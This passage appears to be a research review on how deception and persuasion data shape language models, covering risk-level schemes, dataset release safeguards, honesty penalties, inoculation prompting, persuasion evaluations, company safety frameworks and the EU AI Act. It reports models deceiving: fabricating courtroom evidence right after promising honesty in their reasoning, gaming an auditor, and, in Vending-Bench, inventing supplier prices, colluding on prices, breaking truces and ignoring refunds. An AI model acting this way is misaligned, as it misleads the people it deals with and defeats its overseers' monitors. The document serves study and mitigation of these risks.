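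Each level adds to the safeguards of the levels below it. Level 1 requires ethics approval and documentation. At level 2, researchers keep the work in an isolated repository that logs access, and they publish the method only in general terms. At level 3, they must develop ways to detect and counter the deception as they develop the deception itself. They must also register the project, monitor the system, set conditions for shutting it down, and have outsiders review the work before publication. Level 4 restricts the full method to vetted people and requires an independent security audit and notice to a regulator.

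Cicero scores 2 on every dimension. Meta wanted it to be largely honest, but Cicero discarded messages that would reveal a hostile plan, so its partners could expect cooperation that it did not intend. Meta also didn't tell its 82 human opponents they were playing against a machine. Starace and colleagues place Cicero above level 1 because others could reuse the method of writing friendly messages around a hidden plan, but below level 3 because the harm ended with each game and the system would need extensive rebuilding to work elsewhere.

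This reasoning seems to conflict with other parts of the paper. The paper sets the boundary of level 3 at mechanisms that are "directly transferable and scalable", and elsewhere it describes deceptive techniques from games as directly transferable to fraud. By that standard, Cicero belongs at level 3. The paper also concedes that nobody would have flagged Cicero for classification in advance, since deception was neither its goal nor an expected result. The levels would therefore have brought no safeguards to the project while its design could still be changed.

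### Classifying 2,000 persuasion dialogues

Turing describes a collection of 2,000 dialogues in which one person tries to change another's genuine belief and both privately record what they think. Much of a collection like this would never reach the scoring stage. If the persuader argues sincerely, the dialogue contains persuasion but no deception. If the persuader defends an assigned position without believing it, the dialogue could count as deception, but only if the claim is false and the other person accepts it. Many of the beliefs people argue about are opinions, which no one can simply mark true or false. The levels also apply to systems, so they would apply to a model trained on the dialogues rather than to the dialogues themselves.

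Suppose a developer uses the file to reward a model for shifting beliefs, and the model starts inventing evidence, as the courtroom prosecutor did. One reasonable scoring would be:

- *Ethical principles, 2*: the model partly undermines people's control over their decisions and their ability to understand what it is doing.
- *Severity, 2*: most of the resulting changes of opinion cause recoverable harm, though advice about health or money could do worse.
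- *Reversibility, 2*: the effects of a single conversation tend to fade, but this can take months.
- *Scale, 3*: a chatbot could use the model across a whole platform.
- *Vulnerability, 3*: the private records show what makes particular people give in, and a model could learn to look for people like them.

The project would then belong at level 3, and the developer would also have to build a detector. But another evaluator could point out that Starace and colleagues gave Zelai Xu's Werewolf agent only 2 for scale, although they thought it could run in any text chat. With 2 for vulnerability as well, the same project would drop to level 2, and the developer would no longer have to build a detector.

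The suggested test for borderline cases is whether the mechanism works on real-world material or only in an artificial setting. These dialogues concern people's real beliefs, so the test would favour level 3.

### Weaknesses of the levels

Starace and colleagues did all the scoring themselves, on eight published projects and one of their own, a deceptive game character. They placed the character at level 2, just below the level that would have required them to develop a detector. The score may be fair, but no outside evaluator has checked it. They acknowledge this weakness and call for a study of whether independent evaluators reach the same results.

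Nobody enforces the levels. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the authors propose that institutions adopt their system voluntarily, with ethics boards, conferences and funders asking for a classification. Researchers in a hurry to publish would have an incentive to score their work low. The authors call for a review if a level 2 project grows beyond its original scope, but they don't say what should trigger a new classification when better models make an old method easier to reuse.

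The opening question about deception creates the most serious gap for persuasion data. It excludes models that manipulate people without giving them a false belief, for example by wearing them down or exploiting their loneliness. It also excludes models that make more errors as they try to state more facts, as some did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, unless someone can show that the models do not act as though the claims are true. A better opening question for datasets would be whether the data could help someone change people's beliefs or exploit their weaknesses. Honest persuasion would then receive a score too, and harmless examples could still end up at level 1.

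The duty to develop a detector may also be impossible to meet. Starace and colleagues admit that it requires researchers to solve a problem the field can't yet solve. If an institution accepted any detector, however poor, the requirement would achieve little. For level 4, they propose minimum standards of effectiveness but don't say what those should be.

### What researchers publish and withhold

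Costa and Vicente published their transcripts, results and code. On the NeurIPS conference's checklist for authors, they marked the question about safeguards for data with a high risk of misuse as "not applicable". Elsewhere on the checklist, they write that the labelled deceptive statements could be misused to train more deceptive agents, but that the simplicity of the game reduces this risk. It probably does, since players write at most 200 characters at a time and the mafioso mostly denies one accusation. But the conference's guidelines reserve "not applicable" for papers that pose no such risk, so the two answers conflict.

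*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) released material that someone could reuse without training a model. The game adds a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote the Jester out. After each game, a model writes down what worked for the Jester, and the next Jester's prompt includes these lessons. With the lessons, DeepSeek-V3.1's wins as the Jester rose from three in ten games to seven, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from four to six, but GPT-4.1's fell from seven to six. Ten games per condition are too few to rule out chance. In a larger test that reassigned the roles before every game, GPT-4.1's win rate rose from 62.5% to 93.3%.

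Mittal published the 141 lessons, the prompts and the method for generating more, with a warning against using them to build deceptive systems. The lessons seem fairly harmless, because few fraudsters want to attract suspicion. The method is more general, and Mittal acknowledges that it could generate deceptive prompts outside the game, but says that releasing it lets others inspect this capability. The warning informs careful users but doesn't prevent others from misusing the method.

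Cui and colleagues withheld advice on how to avoid detection. But with the game platform's permission, they published the logs, the processed statements and the code that measures how wolves and villagers differ. A developer could use that code to score a model's drafts and keep those that sound least like a wolf. This would probably help little, since the differences were small and reflected the speaker's role more than whether the speaker was lying.

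In *LieCraft*, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate on a shared mission or sabotage it, in settings such as a hospital or a loan office. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) published the game's code but built no tools for training models on it, because they wanted to observe deception without teaching it. This makes misuse less convenient but doesn't prevent it, because the game already awards points for sabotage that the other players fail to punish, and a developer could use those points as a reward in training.

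Duffy and colleagues released both code and data. They acknowledge that others could misuse tools for analysing persuasion, but argue that the same tools can test countermeasures. None of these researchers trained a model on their own release to find out how much it would help a deceiver. Such a test would give a better basis for deciding whether to release the data than a general statement about dual use.

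### Vetted access and licences

With vetted access, researchers must apply for the data and explain what they want it for. This can keep out casual misusers and leaves a record of who was given a copy. It can't stop an approved user from sharing the data or later using it for another purpose. Strict vetting also excludes independent researchers who might build detectors or find errors, and it makes published results harder to check.

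No published study seems to have tested whether vetting reduces the misuse of deception data. Starace and colleagues propose access controls but don't test them. Such controls may help more when the data is expensive to replace. Restricting access to logs of Diplomacy games played only by models would achieve little if anyone can produce new ones for a few dollars, but restricting access to records of how thousands of real people changed their minds could delay someone who wants to misuse them.

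A licence can forbid training deceptive models while allowing work on detectors. This may influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Scammers will ignore it, and the data's owner will have trouble proving a violation, since it is rarely possible to tell from a model's messages which dialogues it was trained on. The licence is also hard to word. A ban on training models to deceive might prohibit the models needed to test detectors, while a ban on "harmful use" leaves each user to decide what is harmful.

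### Releasing labels separately

A compromise is to publish the conversations and give the labels only to vetted users. Others then can't use the labels to pick out the successful lies, but a model can still learn to deceive by imitating whole conversations. Detector researchers without access lose more than people training a model to deceive, because they need the labels to train their detectors.

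Outsiders may also be able to reconstruct the labels. In hidden-role games, the transcript often reveals the roles at the end. In Diplomacy, the moves show which promises a player broke. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to label these broken promises without human help, though imperfectly.

Private beliefs are probably harder to recover. Starace and colleagues describe earlier work in which a system watched players in a text-based game and identified their motivations with 98% to 100% accuracy, but their beliefs with only 49%. Those players were models with assigned profiles, so the figures may not apply to people, but they suggest that withholding belief labels would protect more than withholding labels that can be worked out from the moves.

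The opposite approach is to publish labels without readable text, as Niculae and colleagues did. This makes the data hard to misuse but also rules out detectors that rely on what a message means.

### Exclusion markers and filtering

Researchers can put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can find the data and leave it out of training. This protects against accidental training, such as when a web crawler collects thousands of successful lies along with ordinary text. It also keeps the data useful for testing, since a model trained on the test may score well from memory. Olson and colleagues worry similarly about well-known games, because strategy guides for them are widely available online.

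The marker works only if developers look for it and it stays with the text. Someone who copies a dialogue into a blog post, translates it or converts the file may lose the marker. A developer who wants deceptive examples can also use the marker to find them.

Filtering is more ambitious because the developer tries to remove deceptive text whether or not it carries a marker. Cicero offers some indirect evidence on how well this works. According to Starace and colleagues, Meta trained Cicero's language model on a truthful subset of the game messages, but the finished system still misled players because it pursued its own plans and withheld messages that would expose them. Filtering may still have helped, since Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did. However, Meta also had Cicero base its messages on its planned moves, which could equally explain the difference. Only a comparison with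 a version of Cicero trained on all the messages could separate the two effects.

Filters also miss lies. If 4.5% of a collection's messages are unlabelled lies, the same share as in the Diplomacy training games, a filter that catches 24% of lies, as the detector by Wongkamjan and colleagues did, would reduce that share only to about 3.5%. Hu and colleagues found that a 1% share of bad medical advice was enough to make one model less honest, though another changed much less. Even a perfect filter for lies would leave in the truthful messages that made the lies believable.

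### Consent and privacy

Games between models avoid most questions of consent. Mittal and Duffy et al. both point out that their logs contain no personal information. This is an advantage over records of people, but logs of models can't show what persuades people.

A person who agrees to play a game or discuss a belief for a study has not necessarily agreed to help train a persuasive model. The consent form should say that others could use the data to train models that persuade or deceive, as well as models that detect deception. It should say whether companies may receive the data. Players on a public gaming site may never have seen such a form, and the site's permission to use their messages doesn't show that the players expected them to be used to train these models.

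Removing names is not enough to protect participants in long personal conversations. Someone who explains why they distrust doctors or left a religion may be recognisable from the story alone. Private notes increase the risk by linking that story to doubts the person didn't tell the other participant and to the argument that persuaded them. Participants may also mention friends or relatives who never agreed to be in the dataset.

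Researchers can reduce these risks by letting participants review their conversations and withdraw them before release. Withdrawal after release is much less useful, because researchers can delete their own copy of a conversation but not the copies others have downloaded or what a model has already learned from them. Researchers could also publish belief scores as broad ranges and restrict access to the private notes.

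## Changing the training so that deception does not pay

Access rules and filters do little about a developer who already has the data and wants a persuasive model, but that developer can still change what the training rewards. Wei and colleagues tried several such changes in their mock courtroom, where a model rewarded only for convincing a juror had gone from inventing about one fact per trial to more than six. They tested each change on the stubborn juror, who starts out 10% sure of guilt.

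### Instructions and clean examples

The simplest remedy is a longer prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote one that defined the 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies and told the model to argue only from the evidence provided. With this prompt, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B used 6.2% fewer types of forbidden strategy per game, and Qwen3-8B used 13.8% fewer.

The researchers also trained the models to imitate games in which their auditing model found no forbidden strategy. Either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, prosecuted 200 of the training cases, and the researchers kept 614 clean games from each source. When the models imitated their own clean games, the number of forbidden strategy types fell by 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and 27.2% for Qwen3-8B. When they imitated GPT-5.4-mini's, it fell by 45.1% for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B.

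These gains faded once the models trained on belief shift alone. The models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others, but all of them soon returned to strategies that the prompt forbade. The reward still favoured whatever convinced the juror most.

One model broke the rules just after restating them. It was prosecuting Samuel Harvey, a horse dealer accused of assaulting an attorney in 1849. In its private reasoning, it wrote that it would avoid every forbidden strategy. It then told the juror about a threatening letter, citing a date and a check against estate records, neither of which appears in the evidence. It also presented the letter as a threat by Harvey, when the letter it quoted was a threat against him. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an admitted plan to deceive would have missed this, because the model had written there that it would be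 honest.

### A penalty for each type of dishonesty

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward itself:

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 *r*_f − 0.3 *n*

The first three terms are the belief shift and the format score, as before. The new term subtracts 0.3 for each of the *n* types of misaligned strategy that the auditing model finds in the game.

As an invented example, leaving out the format score, suppose an honest argument raises the juror's belief by 0.4 and a dishonest one raises it by 0.8. If the dishonest argument uses one forbidden type, its reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, still more than the honest argument's 0.4. If it uses two types, its reward is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, less than the honest argument's. The penalty therefore pushes a model that uses two types to drop one, but may not push it to drop the other.

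Repeated fabrications also count as one type. A prosecutor who invents six witnesses loses 0.3, the same as for inventing one, so if the extra five make the juror more certain, training still favours inventing them. In this example, a penalty above 0.4 per type would leave the prosecutor worse off for using even one type. A developer could also penalise each invented claim, but the auditor's mistakes would then do more harm in long, detailed arguments, including honest ones.

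The table compares models trained with the penalty to models trained on belief shift alone. The penalised models also had the longer prompt and trained for 200 updates instead of 100.

| Training | Types of misaligned strategy per game, 4B | Same, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Same, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | up more than 25% | up more than 25% | +76% | +132% |
| With penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
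| With penalty, after imitating GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The paper doesn't state the baseline for the percentages in the last two rows. If the baseline is the model's ordinary performance before training, the penalty alone leaves the juror about 72% sure of guilt with Qwen3-4B and 57% sure with Qwen3-8B, compared with 96% for the models trained without the penalty.

Some of this large loss of persuasiveness is desirable. A prosecutor who can use only the real evidence should convince a sceptical juror less often when that evidence is weak. Wei and colleagues also attribute the loss to limited exploration, since the models tried few effective honest strategies that training could reinforce. This would explain why GPT-5.4-mini's examples helped much more with the penalty than without it. The examples showed the model honest arguments that worked, and the penalty kept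 fabrication from displacing them. The model's own clean games gave it little advantage by the end of training.

With both measures, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did in the same courtroom. Similar patterns appeared with the larger Qwen3-14B, with a different model as the juror, and in the house-viewing and nutrition conversations.

Most of the reduction from the penalty came from coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, and less came from distortive ones, such as inventing evidence. The invented example suggests a possible reason, which is that a model can give up several kinds of pressure, keep fabricating, and incur only one penalty of 0.3. Wei and colleagues report these results as the number of strategy types per game, so a model that went from inventing two witnesses to inventing six would look unchanged.

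The case of the sailor's stolen clothes shows both the improvement and its limits. The model trained only to shift beliefs had invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video. The penalised model argued from the constable's testimony instead, and the juror's belief in guilt rose to 35% after its first argument and 82% after its second. But it left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had put the bag on her own bed, and it called its facts "independently corroborated" although most of them came from the same constable. Neither counts as misaligned in the audit, because the game allows a prosecutor to withhold evidence and the auditor is instructed not to flag sweeping claims about the strength of a case.

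### Recognising fabrications without avoiding them

Training had made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so Wei and colleagues tried teaching them to recognise them. They collected 481 examples of each of four kinds: the model's inventions, real items of evidence, real items with one detail changed, and real items reworded. The inventions averaged about 10 words and the real items about 33, so the last two kinds kept the model from relying on length or style. They trained the model to label these examples true or false while it was also training to persuade.

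The model trained to label false claims became almost perfect at recognising them, but it still used nearly as many types of misaligned strategy as a model without that training. The penalty improved the model's conduct but did not significantly improve its recognition of false claims. The labelling task rewarded the model for identifying false claims, while the courtroom still rewarded it for using them. A good score on a test of spotting fabrications therefore doesn't show that a model will argue honestly.

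### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A penalty on listed strategies misses any deception that isn't on the list. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener instead. They designed the house-viewing conversation that Wei and colleagues later used.

Their measure, *belief misalignment*, compares the buyer's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation. Let φ be the house's true features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let *b*₀ and *b*ₙ be the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's *n* messages. Then

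*M* = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the differences over all features, ignoring their signs.

Suppose a buyer thinks a garage is 50% likely, and one message from the seller raises this to 90%. If there is no garage, the buyer's distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so *M* is +0.4. If there is a garage, the distance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so *M* is −0.4. A measure of how far the belief moved would give 0.4 in both cases. Abdulhai and colleagues also tested such a measure, which they called deceptive regret.

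Belief misalignment can detect a misleading hint even when every sentence is true, but not silence that leaves an existing false belief in place, because the belief doesn't change. The measure also adds up changes across features, so a truth can cancel a lie. If the seller convinces the buyer equally of a garage that doesn't exist and a backyard that does, the two changes add up to zero. Unlike Ward's definition, the measure doesn't depend on why the seller misled the buyer, so it counts honest mistakes too.

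Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.74 with deceptive regret. With only 60 conversations, that difference is too small to establish that one measure is better.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure to train Llama-3.1-8B on the house-viewing task. They gave the reward at the end of each conversation and based it on every turn, so a misleading impression that built up gradually would count against the seller. The table shows some of the results, with both scores ranging from 0 to 1.

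| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Preference training for success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, compares the final model with the instruction-tuned version. Compared with the model before this training, the reduction is 74%. Neither figure means that the seller told 77.6% or 74% fewer lies, because the raw measure can be negative and the researchers rescaled it.

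Task success fell by about a quarter, though the paper describes the loss as insignificant. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, since a model trained only for success also fell to 0.40. Judging by its label, the model with the best result was rewarded only for low misalignment. A seller that isn't rewarded for bringing in buyers has little reason to mislead them. Wei and colleagues set their models a harder problem by rewarding persuasion and penalising dishonesty at the same time.

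Imitation looks better here than it did in the courtroom. It reduced misalignment by 40% without reducing success, perhaps because no outcome-only training followed to undo it. Prompting models to be truthful was unreliable. It lowered Gemma-2-27B's score from 0.48 to 0.33 but raised Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.67 to 0.75.

This approach requires a list of true facts, which limits its use on game data. In Werewolf, a developer could measure how far a player's messages moved the other players' beliefs away from the true roles. But misleading the others is the werewolf's task, so a model penalised for it would learn to play the role badly. A developer who wants a model that can play a werewolf without deceiving its users needs a way to separate the two kinds of deception.

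### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting attempts such a separation by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. For instance, a developer training a model on lies would put an instruction to lie before each example, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time and published papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

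Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. After training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The team thinks this happens because the instruction makes the examples less surprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a lie a probability *p* of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. The quantity that imitation training minimises, −log *p*, then falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

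Inoculation has been tested against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, including one of insecure code, and the misaligned answers almost disappeared. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, even when tested without the sentence. If training on lies from Diplomacy had the same effect, an inoculated model might behave well in ordinary conversations but still lie in negotiations.

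Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on persuasive but toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. With four of the five inoculation prompts they tried, such as a request for a very mean response, the model's later replies were less harassing than with a safety instruction added only after training. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, according to the model that scored them.

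A later test on the same kind of data was less encouraging. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used three larger models and mixed clean examples into the training data. Inoculation lowered the harassment score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.25 to 0.18 for Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.20 for Gemma, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.20 for OLMo. Fine-tuning also made the replies unpersuasive with or without inoculation, so the test can't show whether a model could stay persuasive without being abusive.

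No published test seems to have applied inoculation to records of hidden-role games, negotiation or betrayal. The Reddit replies contain persuasion, but the researchers measured harassment, not deception. In the closest test on false statements, Dubiński and colleagues used wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the training instruction after training brought misaligned answers back.

Users can exploit this, because they can type the instruction themselves. Africa and Holmes tested this on three datasets of harmful advice and one of odd tastes in art. Wherever the test was informative, typing the instruction made 12% to 32% of an inoculated model's answers misaligned. They then replaced the English instruction with a new token that no user can type, trained it to stand for the bad behaviour, and deleted it before deployment. After that, typing the English instruction made at most 8%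 of answers misaligned. This did not solve the problem on the Reddit data, where asking for the bad behaviour brought it out more strongly than after ordinary inoculation.

Finding a good instruction can also be difficult. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which draw out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protect better against it. Yet telling the model to *behave* as if a wrong answer were correct worked much better than telling it to *respond* as if it were. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts often fail to draw out the behaviour, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests. GPT-5.5 never lied in the customer-service test, even when told to, so it might be hard to inoculate against lying.

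Both original teams tested the method only on models trained by imitation. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite Wong and colleagues, who found that it gave only partial protection when models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The method may therefore help less with models that learn to fabricate through rewards, as the prosecutors did, than with models that imitate recorded lies.

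### Dishonesty that the judge misses

A penalty discourages deception only if the deception is caught often enough. In the invented courtroom example, dishonesty lost its advantage because the auditor caught both types. If the auditor caught each type only half the time, the average penalty would fall to 0.3, and the dishonest argument would score 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the honest one. With a detector that catches 24% of lies, as the one by Wongkamjan and colleagues did in Diplomacy, the average penalty for a single lie would be only 0.07.

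Raising the penalty to about 1.7 would make up for such a weak detector, but only if the detector were equally likely to catch every lie. Otherwise, training would favour the lies it is more likely to miss. In He and colleagues' experiment, deception shifted from outright falsification to concealment and equivocation even without a penalty. Penalising detected falsehoods would push a model further towards concealment and equivocation.

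This also makes the measured improvement uncertain. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. If the prosecutor learned to phrase its inventions so that this auditor missed them, the count would fall even though the prosecutor was no more honest. The human review of the audit is some reassurance, since it included penalised models after 100 updates, but it didn't cover models from the end of training. The researchers changed the juror in one test, but that doesn't address the problem, and they describe no test with a different auditor.

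Inoculation avoids part of this difficulty because a developer can add the same instruction to every example without knowing which ones contain lies. Wichers and colleagues found that adding it to clean data did little harm in most of their tests. The developer still needs a judge to check whether the method worked.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) assumes that the judge will be imperfect. It adds labels during training that describe the evaluation, so that a model might learn how behaviour under weak feedback should differ from behaviour under stronger oversight. So far, two small experiments, meant only as a proof of concept, support the idea.

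The courtroom auditor had a complete list of the evidence. Few real conversations come with one, and nobody can write one for a dialogue about someone's religion or politics. A developer who uses a penalty for such dialogues should at least measure the result with a different auditor and with people who haven't seen either auditor's verdicts.

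## Tests, company rules and laws for deployed models

Even after penalising dishonesty in training, a developer has to check how the finished model behaves. Researchers test whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion when asked, whether it changes what people believe and do, and whether it lies in a negotiation when it would gain from lying. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

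### Willingness to attempt harmful persuasion

In August 2025, the research organisation FAR AI released the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which prompts a model to persuade someone of a claim and measures how often the model tries. The claims range from harmless ones, such as that cake is better than pie, to arguments for joining a terrorist group. Leading models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit it.

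*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer models, which their developers have since replaced. On topics that the researchers class as uncontroversially harmful, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro almost always tried, compared with 35% of the time for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests.

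Gemini's rate fell to 75% without the two sentences in the prompt that described the exercise as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90% when Gemini reasoned briefly before answering and about 25% when it reasoned at length, while the other two models stayed near zero either way. A developer therefore has to test every setting it offers to customers.

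The test counts only attempts that someone requested, so it would miss a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, like the one Williams and colleagues trained on user approval. It also can't show whether the attempts would work, and Kowal and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically try such arguments on people.

### Success with human participants

Google DeepMind measures success on less dangerous subjects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

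Participants first rated a belief from 0 to 100. They then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, read information cards. Afterwards, they rated the belief again and chose whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to put money behind it. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading.

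The model had a hidden goal in both conditions. In one, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. They measured *propensity* (how often manipulative tactics appeared) and *efficacy* (how much more people's beliefs and actions changed than in the control group).

Gemini used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and countries, so a developer can't assume that a model tested on British politics will have the same effect on Indian investors. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict its success, so developers can't rely on counting tactics in transcripts, even though this is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

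Efficacy is also a flawed measure of manipulation because it counts people who were persuaded by a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy for this reason. A better comparison would add a model that argues for the same side openly and honestly.

Small samples can also make a model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers an earlier round of these tests. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that it did so more effectively. The average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference. Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is the most likely explanation. Even if they are wrong, the result is only weak evidence that Gemini had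 not become more effective.

### Conduct in negotiation

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It sets prices, answers customers and negotiates with suppliers by email, but nobody asks it to persuade or manipulate. Epoch AI, in *Vending-Bench 2*, describes some of the suppliers as adversarial. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

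TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the results Andon Labs reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Opus 5 invented competing offers to get lower prices from suppliers. It proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two by a GPT model and one by Kimi. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

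Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. The models could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

Andon Labs tested three newer models in September. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company counts a false statement as a lie rather than a mistake only if the true figure was in the text the model could read at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

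Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. The model then falsely told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation and inventing a price history as lying. The soda claim also fits Ward's definition of deception, since the model knew the real price and used a false one to win the discount.

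The table gives average earnings when each model played alone. (TechRepublic links Opus 5's figure to the competitive version, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists it as the score for single-player runs.)

| Model | Final balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
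| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

The most profitable model never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception. The table can't show whether lying helped the others, because the models differ in many other ways. Andon Labs gives examples of lying but no rates, so readers can't rank the four models that lied by how often they did it.

A newer model may improve in one respect but not in another. Opus 5 took part in or proposed price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but it kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for, which a count of false statements would not include.

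### What the companies require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The original 2023 version included persuasion as one of four risks, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower on each risk after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, so a persuasion score could no longer block a release under the framework. It explained that the framework now covered only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

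OpenAI's reasoning fits the evidence that the effects of a single conversation are usually modest and fade. But a threshold designed for catastrophes does not cover fraud or small losses spread across millions of customers.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 (2026) keeps this level. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

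Once a model reaches the level, Google must develop safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring and user verification, and test how easily someone could get around them. It must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before any external release. For the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the stronger security it recommends for models that could automate AI research. It argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

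Google calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially. The framework also has a lower level that triggers proportionate safeguards for biological and chemical weapons, but no such level for manipulation. Google may also consider whether other companies offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, they would all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

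Anthropic relies mainly on a usage policy, which applies to customers whatever the model's capabilities. The policy bans uses such as fraud and political influence operations, and requires businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to an AI. Anthropic can restrict or close the accounts of customers who break the rules. The policy doesn't help much when a model misbehaves without being asked. Anthropic also tells its models not to deceive the people they deal with, in its published constitution for Claude, yet Opus 5 invented supplier quotes when instructed only to make money.

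xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dual-use capabilities, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

### The European ban on manipulative systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and has no expiry date, so it will still be in force in December 2026. To prove a violation, a regulator has to establish five things:

1. Someone sold or supplied an AI system in the EU, put it into service or used it.
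2. The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, someone made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. That decision caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

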